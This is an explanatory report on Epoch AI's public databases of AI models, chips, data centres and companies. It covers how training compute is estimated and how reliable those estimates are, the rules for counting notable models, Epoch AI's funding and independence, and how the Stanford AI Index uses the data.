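# Epoch AI's public databases as evidence for AI forecasting

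## What Epoch AI's databases contain and how they began

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps free public databases on artificial intelligence. The oldest covers AI models and the resources used to train them. Others cover AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the companies that pay for both. AI developers publish some of these figures and keep many secret, so outsiders have to piece together how fast the field is growing from papers, accounts, permits and photographs. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), the institute's director, Jaime Sevilla, argues that by default a few people close to the technology will hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers will get a partial, delayed view.

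Much of the data consists of counts of arithmetic operations. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication. Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model does its task well. The model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a different quantity that is easy to confuse with FLOP.

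Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, an 8 followed by 23 zeros. Because these totals are so large, people compare models' training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and a fourfold increase is about 0.6 of one.

### From a list of papers to an institute

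The project began while Sevilla was a PhD student in AI. In October 2024 he told Filan, in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, episode 37 of the AXRP podcast, that he had been surprised to find no systematic study of the trends that matter. He knew of very little beyond a 2018 OpenAI post on AI and compute. So he and Pablo Villalobos, now a colleague at Epoch AI, took about a hundred important machine learning papers and recorded each model's size and the resources that went into it. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, adds that Sevilla had started the PhD at Aberdeen in 2020, that the pandemic kept him indoors, and that the two read the papers in their spare time.

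The databases began with parameter counts, which were the easiest data to find. Sevilla's post *Parameter count of ML systems through time* introduced a rough dataset of them, though he conceded that parameter count was "hardly the most important metric" about the systems. A fuller release, Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, covered 139 systems dated between 1952 and 2021. Estimating compute took more work. In an early 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, Sevilla said that the group had examined the two estimation methods in OpenAI's post, judged them basically sound and adopted them.

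Sevilla paused the PhD and called for volunteers. Their paper on compute trends came out in early 2022, and in April of that year, as Henshall reports, the volunteers became an organisation. (Epoch AI's own catalogue of datasets gives 2021 as the founding year, which fits the project better than the organisation.)

Sevilla told Filan that the institute collects data, analyses it, and combines the results into quantitative pictures of where AI is going. Filan suggested that this made Epoch AI a mix of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global trends, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Sevilla agreed only in part. He said that Epoch AI makes its own datasets, while Our World in Data mostly compiles other people's findings. He also said that Epoch AI looks at AI directly and relies less than AI Impacts on surveys and analogies with other technologies.

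Unlike Our World in Data, which compiles other people's measurements, Epoch AI often has no existing measurement to cite. Sevilla acknowledged that there is "a lot of guesswork involved" in finding out which chips trained a model and for how long.

Governments use the results anyway. President Biden's executive order on AI put extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan he did not know how the drafters chose that figure, but suspected they had looked at Epoch AI's data and picked one that no model had yet reached. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told Henshall there is "no other database in the world which is that exhaustive and rigorous". Heim was part of Epoch AI's founding group and was still affiliated with the organization, so his opinion is not fully independent.

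### The AI Models database

The main database has one row per model. In late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI's *Records* sorts the columns into training details, bibliographic details (such as authors and citations), and metadata (such as notes and a confidence label). The columns range from nearly full to nearly empty.

| Field | Value for Llama 2-70B | Share of models with a value |
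|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 18 July 2023 | nearly 100% |
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | 64% |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 38% |
| Training hardware | Nvidia A100 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
| Training cost (2023 dollars) | about $1.1 million | 6% |
| Utilization (share of the chips' peak speed) | 0.42 | 2% |

A chart of training compute can therefore include at most 1,429 of the 3,731 models, and a chart of training cost can include at most 225. The gaps are unlikely to be random. Sevilla told Filan that the leading laboratories have become more reluctant to share details, so values tend to be missing or rough for the models people most want to know about.

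Readers can use the notes columns to check the values. For Llama 2-70B, the note gives two estimates of training compute. The first, based on the hours the chips ran, is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the second, based on the size of the model and its training text, is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The recorded value lies between them. A reader who thinks one of the inputs is wrong can change it and redo the calculation.

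Each record also has a confidence label. Epoch AI defines a Confident record as accurate within a factor of 3, a Likely one within 10, and a Speculative one within about 30 (one and a half orders of magnitude), in either direction. A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and it describes the least certain of the three, so a model labeled Speculative may still have an accurate parameter count.

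A model's date in the databases is when it was published or released, not when it was trained. If Epoch AI knows only the year, it enters 1 July, which creates an artificial cluster in the middle of some years. The documentation is inconsistent about which models count as frontier models, the largest of their time. *Records* defines them as the top five by training compute at release, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) includes the top ten.

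An automated Google search finds new models every week, and staff add others by hand from papers, news and literature reviews. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but it acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive and asks readers to email about mistakes or omissions. According to *Database updates*, staff add entries nearly every day but may leave the compute estimate for later. The newest entries will therefore tend to have the most missing data, which is the first thing to check for if a chart shows a slowdown in its last few months.

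Epoch AI exports the whole database daily as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open. Under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, anyone can copy and reuse the data if they credit the source. Because the file changes every day, analysts who want others to be able to repeat their work should keep a dated copy of the file they used.

### Chips

Some chips can do far more computation than others, so Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count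 as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The sales database estimates how many AI chips the main designers have shipped, a figure they mostly do not disclose. For Nvidia, the largest designer, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing, splits it among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Google obtains its chips through Broadcom, so the estimate for Google uses Broadcom's revenue, an estimate of what each chip costs to make, and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

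Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's chip estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These estimates are close for a method that starts from an income statement, and the model's 90% intervals usually span a factor of about two. The Hopper match is weaker evidence of accuracy because Epoch AI considered the same disclosure when setting its Hopper prices. The Blackwell estimate is 15% low, and Epoch AI offers several possible reasons without settling on one. Other chip designers provide less information to check the estimates against, and Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures.

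Computing capacity sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. This figure measures theoretical capacity, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by a newer index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

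Separate databases track where the chips go after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses sellers' disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate which companies own them, and excludes smuggled chips from China's total. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to an imports database based on customs and production records, 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also catalogues the specifications of over 180 chips.

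### Data centres

The best evidence about data centres is physical. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data centre database, staff get a rough location from news or company announcements and then look for the site in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits give details that the images cannot show, such as the capacity of the generators and the number of buildings still to be built.

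Epoch AI's staff estimate a data center's size from its cooling equipment, since computers turn their electricity into heat. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of products, and divide the total by an overhead factor to get the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. They then divide IT power by the power each chip needs, servers included, to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. They used the model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

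The cooling model can also be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Where Epoch AI has another value to compare with, the model's estimates fall between 77% and 118% of that value, but Epoch AI tuned the model on those same values, so estimates for new sites may well be less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans visible from outside.

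In late November 2026 the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The largest by power was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It is a large, mostly American sample rather than a census. An older list of over 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers has not been updated since March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

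*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the method is public but does not detail how to analyse the images, which could make the work hard for others to repeat. The current documentation partly addresses this with annotated images and the formulas, though a newcomer would still need practice to tell a condenser from a cooling tower. The alternative that FAS mentions, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is available only for purchase.

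### Companies and the computing they use

The companies database records revenue, funding, staff, users and spending on compute for developers near the frontier. The figures come from company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that none is completely reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims. This database also uses the labels Confident and Likely, but here they grade the source and how specific it is, rather than standing for a factor of 3 or 10. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023 and almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

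Estimating how much computing capacity a developer can use is harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates for five developers. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For the other four, the evidence comes from scattered disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own work on data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the Monte Carlo model that combines these sources. The model repeatedly draws a plausible value for each uncertain input, and the spread of the results becomes the interval around the estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges "some guesswork" in the inputs.

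For the end of 2025, the central estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. The 90% intervals, 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for Google DeepMind, overlap too much to tell which had more. The data do indicate that SpaceXAI, at 0.55 to 0.70 million, was well behind both.

These hardware databases depend on one another. Epoch AI uses its estimates of chip sales to estimate who owns which chips, and often uses those ownership estimates to infer which chips a data centre contains. It also measures the coverage of the data-centre database against the same sales figures. If the assumed price of an Nvidia chip is wrong, the error spreads from the sales estimates to the other databases, so agreement between two of the databases is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigators.

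The rest of Epoch AI's catalogue includes test results for AI models, polls on AI at work, software vulnerabilities, and usage data from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 Americans.

### Money and independence

Most of Epoch AI's donated money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from it since June 2022, totalling about $48 million. The latest, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million, and an earlier one of $2.7 million went to the data-centre tracker. No other donor with a published amount has given as much as $1 million.

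Epoch AI also works for the companies it measures. It has built mathematics benchmarks for OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. Its clients also include investment firms and government bodies. It says it does not lobby, recommend policies or take a position on whether AI progress is good. It also says that before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because it expects them to pay off in the futures where its work matters most. This reasoning is fair, but the investments give it a financial interest in the industry whose growth it estimates.

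The sharpest criticism so far concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned to test AI models. Epoch AI told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked, and OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. In *What is Epoch?*, Sevilla called not telling all contributors a mistake and accepted that the exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. He promised that in future Epoch AI would tell all contributors about funding, name every benchmark's funders at release, keep ownership of its benchmarks, and offer AI companies equal access to them.

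Anyone can download the model records and compare their notes with the papers they cite. FrontierMath could not have this safeguard because it is a private test. The safeguard is weakest where a client keeps its model's details secret and the entry is an estimate based on little public evidence.

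## How to estimate a model's training compute

How Epoch AI finds a model's training compute depends on how much the developer has published. If the developer reports a total, staff enter it. If not, according to Epoch AI's documentation, they prefer to count the operations from the model's size and training data, and otherwise estimate the total from the chips used and the training time. When developers publish too little for either method, staff infer a figure from the model's test scores. The database has a field for the method, which is worth checking first because a reported total and a guess from test scores look the same on a chart.

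### Reported figures

Even a developer's own figure may need converting, because people count FLOP differently. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some authors count as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how chip makers quote speed, so a figure that counts it as one will be half as large as it should be. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

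The estimate also depends on which parts of training it covers. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommends including pretraining, the long first stage of training, but leaving out the trial runs in which developers test different versions, partly because developers seldom report them. The figure therefore covers only the finished model, and the research behind it may have used far more compute. The rule for fine-tuning, which adapts a model after pretraining, is less clear. One page of the documentation puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while Epoch AI's guide to the fields includes it in the total. The difference is small for most older models but could be large for a model that goes through a long second stage of training.

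Some developers report a comparison instead of a total. Inflection, an American AI company, reported that Inflection-2 used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but said only that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, and 40% of Epoch AI's estimate is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the weaker Inflection-2 used, so Epoch AI's staff entered 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2.5 instead.

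### Counting operations

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes an example and produces an output. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters so that the output improves. The forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the model, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because for each layer the computer calculates both the change to the parameters and the error to pass back to the layer before. That makes six operations per connection for every example. In a language model the connections roughly equal the parameters, and the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives the usual formula:

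Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

Epoch AI prefers the formula because it needs only three numbers and no assumption about hardware. It is inaccurate when the parameter count doesn't reflect how much computation the model does. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only the active parameters count. If such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, entering the full 400 billion makes the estimate ten times too high. Image networks apply the same few parameters at many positions in a picture, so the formula gives too low a figure unless the analyst counts connections instead of parameters.

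A milder error occurs with the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Epoch AI adds up its operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from 62 million parameters that convert words into numbers. The computer looks these up in a table without doing any arithmetic. If they are left out, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18. In a model with tens of billions of parameters, the lookup table is a tiny share of the total, so the error mostly disappears.

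The number of passes through the training data is easy to overlook, and the database lists it for only 22% of models. If a developer made four passes and didn't report it, an estimate that assumes one pass will be a quarter of the true figure.

### Working from the hardware

The other direct method multiplies what the chips could have done by the share they actually did:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

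Take ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post gave roughly 2,500 V100-days for the largest version, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for a day. It didn't give the number format. Sevilla and colleagues assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company in 2020 would probably have optimised such an expensive run, and Nvidia's data sheet lists 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the V100 in that format. They would normally have assumed a utilization of 30 to 40%, but took the lower end because a model's design has to suit the V100's specialised circuits to get full speed from them. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

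2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Only the chip type and the chip-days came from OpenAI.

Analysts nearly always have to guess the utilization, but the guess is usually not far off. Sevilla and colleagues collected reported rates for large models: 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard, 44 to 52% for a team that tried hard to maximise it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. An analyst who assumed 40% for all of them would have been off by a factor of 1.6 at worst. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model for a week on one V100 but reported neither the format nor whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, which could change the estimate fourfold. If a developer doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI may have to guess it from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its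 own chips of that generation.

The inputs are often missing, especially utilization, which Epoch AI has for 63 models, or 2%. These values are model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts only the operations that contribute to training. A separate column, with 25 values, gives a rate that includes every operation the chips performed, even those repeated to save memory. Using that rate in the formula would make the estimate too high.

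### Checking a record by both routes

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B for both methods, so its record has the two estimates mentioned earlier. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. In its note, Epoch AI multiplies these hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, a peak speed of 311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 0.40, and gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta also reported 2 trillion training tokens, which the model processed once. Six times 70 billion parameters times 2 trillion tokens is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%. Because they share almost no inputs, a serious mistake in either would probably have produced a larger gap.

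The same record lists a utilization of 0.4191975017, which someone evidently calculated from the recorded compute. Dividing that compute, 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, by what the chips could have done in those hours at a rounded peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s gives the same number to all ten decimal places. The utilization therefore can't serve as a third piece of evidence for the compute, however precise it looks. If other entries in that column were calculated the same way, measured utilization is even rarer than the 2% figure suggests.

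The two estimates also match closely for models other than Llama 2-70B. Sevilla and colleagues made both estimates for a few models where they had the details, and the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. However, the most interesting models now lack the good documentation that those models had.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Benchmark imputation needs nothing from the developer except a model that people can test. It relies on the tendency of models with more training compute to score higher. Epoch AI's procedure for language models goes roughly like this:

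1. Collect scores on many benchmarks (standard tests), both for models with known compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve through the models with known compute, with compute along the bottom and the score up the side.
3. Find the model's score on the curve and read off the compute that corresponds to it.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.
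5. Combine it with anything else known about the developer's resources.

The curve flattens at both ends, so a model's score on a benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for it is of little use for estimating its training compute. Near the top of the scale, a difference of a couple of points can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

The main assumption is that the unknown model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the known ones. Training methods improve every year, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the rest.

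| Hidden model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
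| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is better than one might expect from benchmark results alone. But this comes from only seven tests, on models from three developers that all publish details of their training. Epoch AI needs the method for companies that don't, and their techniques may put their models further from the curve.

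DeepSeek-V2 shows what happens then. It scored well for the compute it used, so its scores pointed to a much larger training run. A model released later than the ones on the curve will tend to have the same problem, and for this reason Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also leaves out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and can score higher without more training. (Anyone studying how scores depend on compute should filter out all imputed values, because the scores went into them.)

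### Gemini Ultra: two guesses that agreed

Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, is the best-known case in which Epoch AI combined methods. Google hadn't disclosed enough for a direct calculation. Sevilla told Filan that the team first made a hardware estimate by guessing how many of Google's chips the run had used and for how long. It then compared Gemini Ultra's published test scores with those of other models to estimate how large a training run would produce them. The two estimates were similar, and Epoch AI settled on about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla called the figure a guess and said it "could be off by a factor of five", which means anywhere from 1 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

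The agreement between the hardware estimate and the benchmark estimate carries some weight because the two are partly independent. A mistake about the number of chips doesn't affect the test scores, and an unusually efficient model doesn't change the number of chips. But the same team made both estimates, and it could reasonably have chosen higher or lower inputs for the hardware one. If the analysts had the benchmark result in mind when they chose a figure for the length of the training run, that choice produced some of the agreement. The benchmark estimate also relied on compute figures for other models, some of which were themselves estimates.

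Agreement between the two methods is also less surprising when the analysts already have a rough idea of the answer. Suppose they knew that the true value lay between 10^25 and 10^26, and each method gave a random point in that range on a logarithmic scale. The two results would still fall within a factor of two of each other about half the time. The match is a reason to prefer 5 × 10^25 to some other number in the range, but it doesn't narrow the range much, and Sevilla's factor of five seems about right.

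### What the confidence labels mean

Each of Epoch AI's confidence labels stands for a 90% interval, so if the labels are accurate, about one in ten records labeled Confident is off by more than a factor of three.

Epoch AI bases the confidence label on which inputs the estimator had to assume. A record is Confident if the developer reported everything, or if the only assumption is a typical utilization. MedBERT is Likely because its number format is unknown. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Choosing a label takes some judgement. The definitions on Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, allow a Likely label for an estimate based on a detailed leak, and one could argue that GPT-4 qualifies.

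The confidence labels are also crude. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP "Speculative", which implies a range of about a factor of 31 in either direction, from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The low end is less than Llama 2-70B used, which is hard to believe because GPT-4 came out earlier and was much stronger. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calls the same estimate "Low-precision" and reserves "Speculative" for weaker estimates. For a single important model, the notes on the entry are a better guide than the label.

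### When developers stop disclosing

The main problem with these methods is that the largest developers no longer publish the information that the better ones need. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The report's claim that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently is too optimistic. Counting operations requires the parameter count and dataset size, and the hardware method is guesswork without the training time. The remaining method, estimating from test scores, doesn't work for reasoning models. According to the report, its own comparison of American and Chinese training compute for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because the American developers haven't reported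 theirs.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which goes up to mid-2025, shows how uneven the evidence on training compute is. Of its 33 models, 19 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but all nine "High-precision" estimates are for models from other developers, such as Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure.

One of the eight is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025. Epoch AI includes it because it is probably built on a model at least as capable as an earlier one above the threshold, and Google has the chips to train at that scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, does have an estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, but it rests on a series of guesses. Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had inferred from test scores, and assumes that Opus 4 took more because it is larger. It gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

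Financial information also leaves a model's training compute uncertain. To explain why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI relied on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending. Those sums cover experiments as well as final training runs, so the share spent on any one model must also be estimated.

Epoch AI's defence is that it publishes its reasoning for each entry, marks Speculative values with a question mark on its charts, and tells readers not to treat those values as very precise. This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, and a reasoned guess with a wide interval is more useful than no estimate.

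An interval doesn't help with models that have no compute estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at the models in Our World in Data's chart and found that half had no estimate. None of the leading models had a figure from its developer, and almost none of those from the past year had even a crude estimate. Outsiders also can't check whether nine in ten Speculative estimates fall within a factor of 31 of the true value, because developers keep the true figures secret.

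Developers could reduce the need for estimates by reporting their training compute. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asked researchers and engineers to do this consistently, partly so that others could tell how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish the number, since they already track it.

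In a partial disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the release also put most of Anthropic's frontier models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them well below it, including later training stages. Anthropic was referring to most of the Claude models it released in 2026. It gave only this upper limit, with no figure for any particular model, and the limit doesn't cover Opus 4. Still, Epoch AI's central estimate for Opus 4 is higher than the limit for most of the models that followed it, which suggests that the estimate may be too high.

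Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated the first training run of the later Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov instead assumed 16-bit numbers and a lower utilization, and halved the hardware estimate from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

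## How to count notable models, and what the Stanford AI Index adds

Statistics such as "the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025" come from counting rows in Epoch AI's database. The count depends on which models staff have added so far and which of those they have marked as notable. By late November 2026, they had marked 1,128 of the 3,731 models, or 30%. Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends this subset for data analysis. The full list also contains models collected for other research projects, so its mix partly reflects what Epoch AI was studying at the time.

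### The rules for notable models

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* allows a model into the database only if reliable documents confirm that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, it has a learning component, and someone has trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, has no paper of its own but qualifies because other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch AI excludes *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, a historically significant theoretical work on similar machines, because it describes no trained model.

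A model in the database is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- It has more than 5,000 citations.
- Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.
- It has more than a million monthly users.
- It was the best existing model for some task of genuine interest.
- It has a similar level of historical significance.
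- Staff judge it to be equally notable for some other reason.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* easily qualifies as notable, with over 5,000 citations and a model that advanced the state of the art in playing games. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* doesn't qualify because it has few citations, its models were small, and its experiments were designed to measure how performance changes with scale, not to set a record.

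The cost criterion gets stricter over time. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that model's cost, so a $300 million model raises it to $3 million. In September 2025 Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $2 million model could have met the criterion a few years ago but fail it now.

Staff have the most freedom in deciding what was state of the art. They normally look for a top result on a recognised benchmark. To count as recognised, a benchmark needs 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff also accept other convincing evidence. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, qualified through comparisons on a weather database that isn't itself a benchmark. For historical significance, they look at textbooks, reviews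 and citations by later notable models, since many early neural networks performed worse than rival methods but still shaped the field. The last criterion can admit a model that is unusually cheap for its performance, even if it isn't the best.

This discretion is reasonable, because a mechanical rule would miss GraphCast, but it makes the count hard to reproduce. The database has a column for the criteria each model meets, but staff discretion isn't among the five values the documentation lists for it.

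When a developer releases several sizes of a model together, Epoch AI's staff prefer to list the one that used the most compute, and add others if they are notable in their own right. Without this rule, a company could move up the rankings by releasing the same design in many sizes.

### Thresholds that have changed

Epoch AI's pages give different figures for the citation criterion. The detailed rules listed 5,000 citations in June 2026, but the data page still listed 1,000 on 23 November. The lower figure is at least as old as the *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, which also had no cost criterion. The *Changelog*, as of May 2026, mentions neither the higher citation figure nor the added cost criterion. Epoch AI probably uses the 5,000 figure, since it appears in the fuller document, but users can check by filtering the file for models marked "highly cited" and finding the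 lowest citation count.

Raising the citation threshold mostly affects older models, because recent ones have had little time to collect even 1,000 citations and usually qualify in other ways. If staff apply the new threshold to the whole database, some older research models will lose their notable status, and growth in the number of notable models will look steeper than under the old rule.

Epoch AI used to define frontier models as the top ten and now defines them as the top five. Its data page still used the top ten in late July 2026 but had changed to the top five by early October. The November pages all use the top five, which gives 138 frontier models. The narrower group has higher average compute, so anyone who joins an old top-ten chart to new top-five data will see a jump caused by the change in definition. Many older studies used the top ten, so they need the same care.

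Large-scale models are easier to compare over time because their threshold is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, a number some regulatory frameworks also use. But reaching it becomes less of an achievement as computing gets cheaper. The 521 models counted also include some that Epoch AI only suspects of reaching the threshold, which is why the database column is called "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP".

### How the AI Index uses the records

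Stanford HAI's AI Index covers far more than models, including patents, publications, energy use and the movement of researchers between countries. It relies heavily on outside data. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) uses publication records from the OpenAlex catalogue, patents from the European Patent Office and notable models from Epoch AI. Epoch AI records individual models and revises its database all year, while Stanford HAI copies the database once a year and counts the models in it.

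When Epoch AI and Stanford HAI report the same number of notable models, the agreement confirms only that Stanford HAI copied and counted Epoch AI's data correctly. If Epoch AI has missed a model, the AI Index will miss it too. The staff also overlap, as Epoch AI's Robi Rahman led the work on the nationality of notable models for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024).

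The AI Index breaks notable models down by country, sector and type of release, and each edition preserves the counts as they stood at the time. Epoch AI's 2024 guide describes monthly backups of the database, but these went to Epoch's own storage, so an old edition of the AI Index may be the easiest way to find out what the database used to show.

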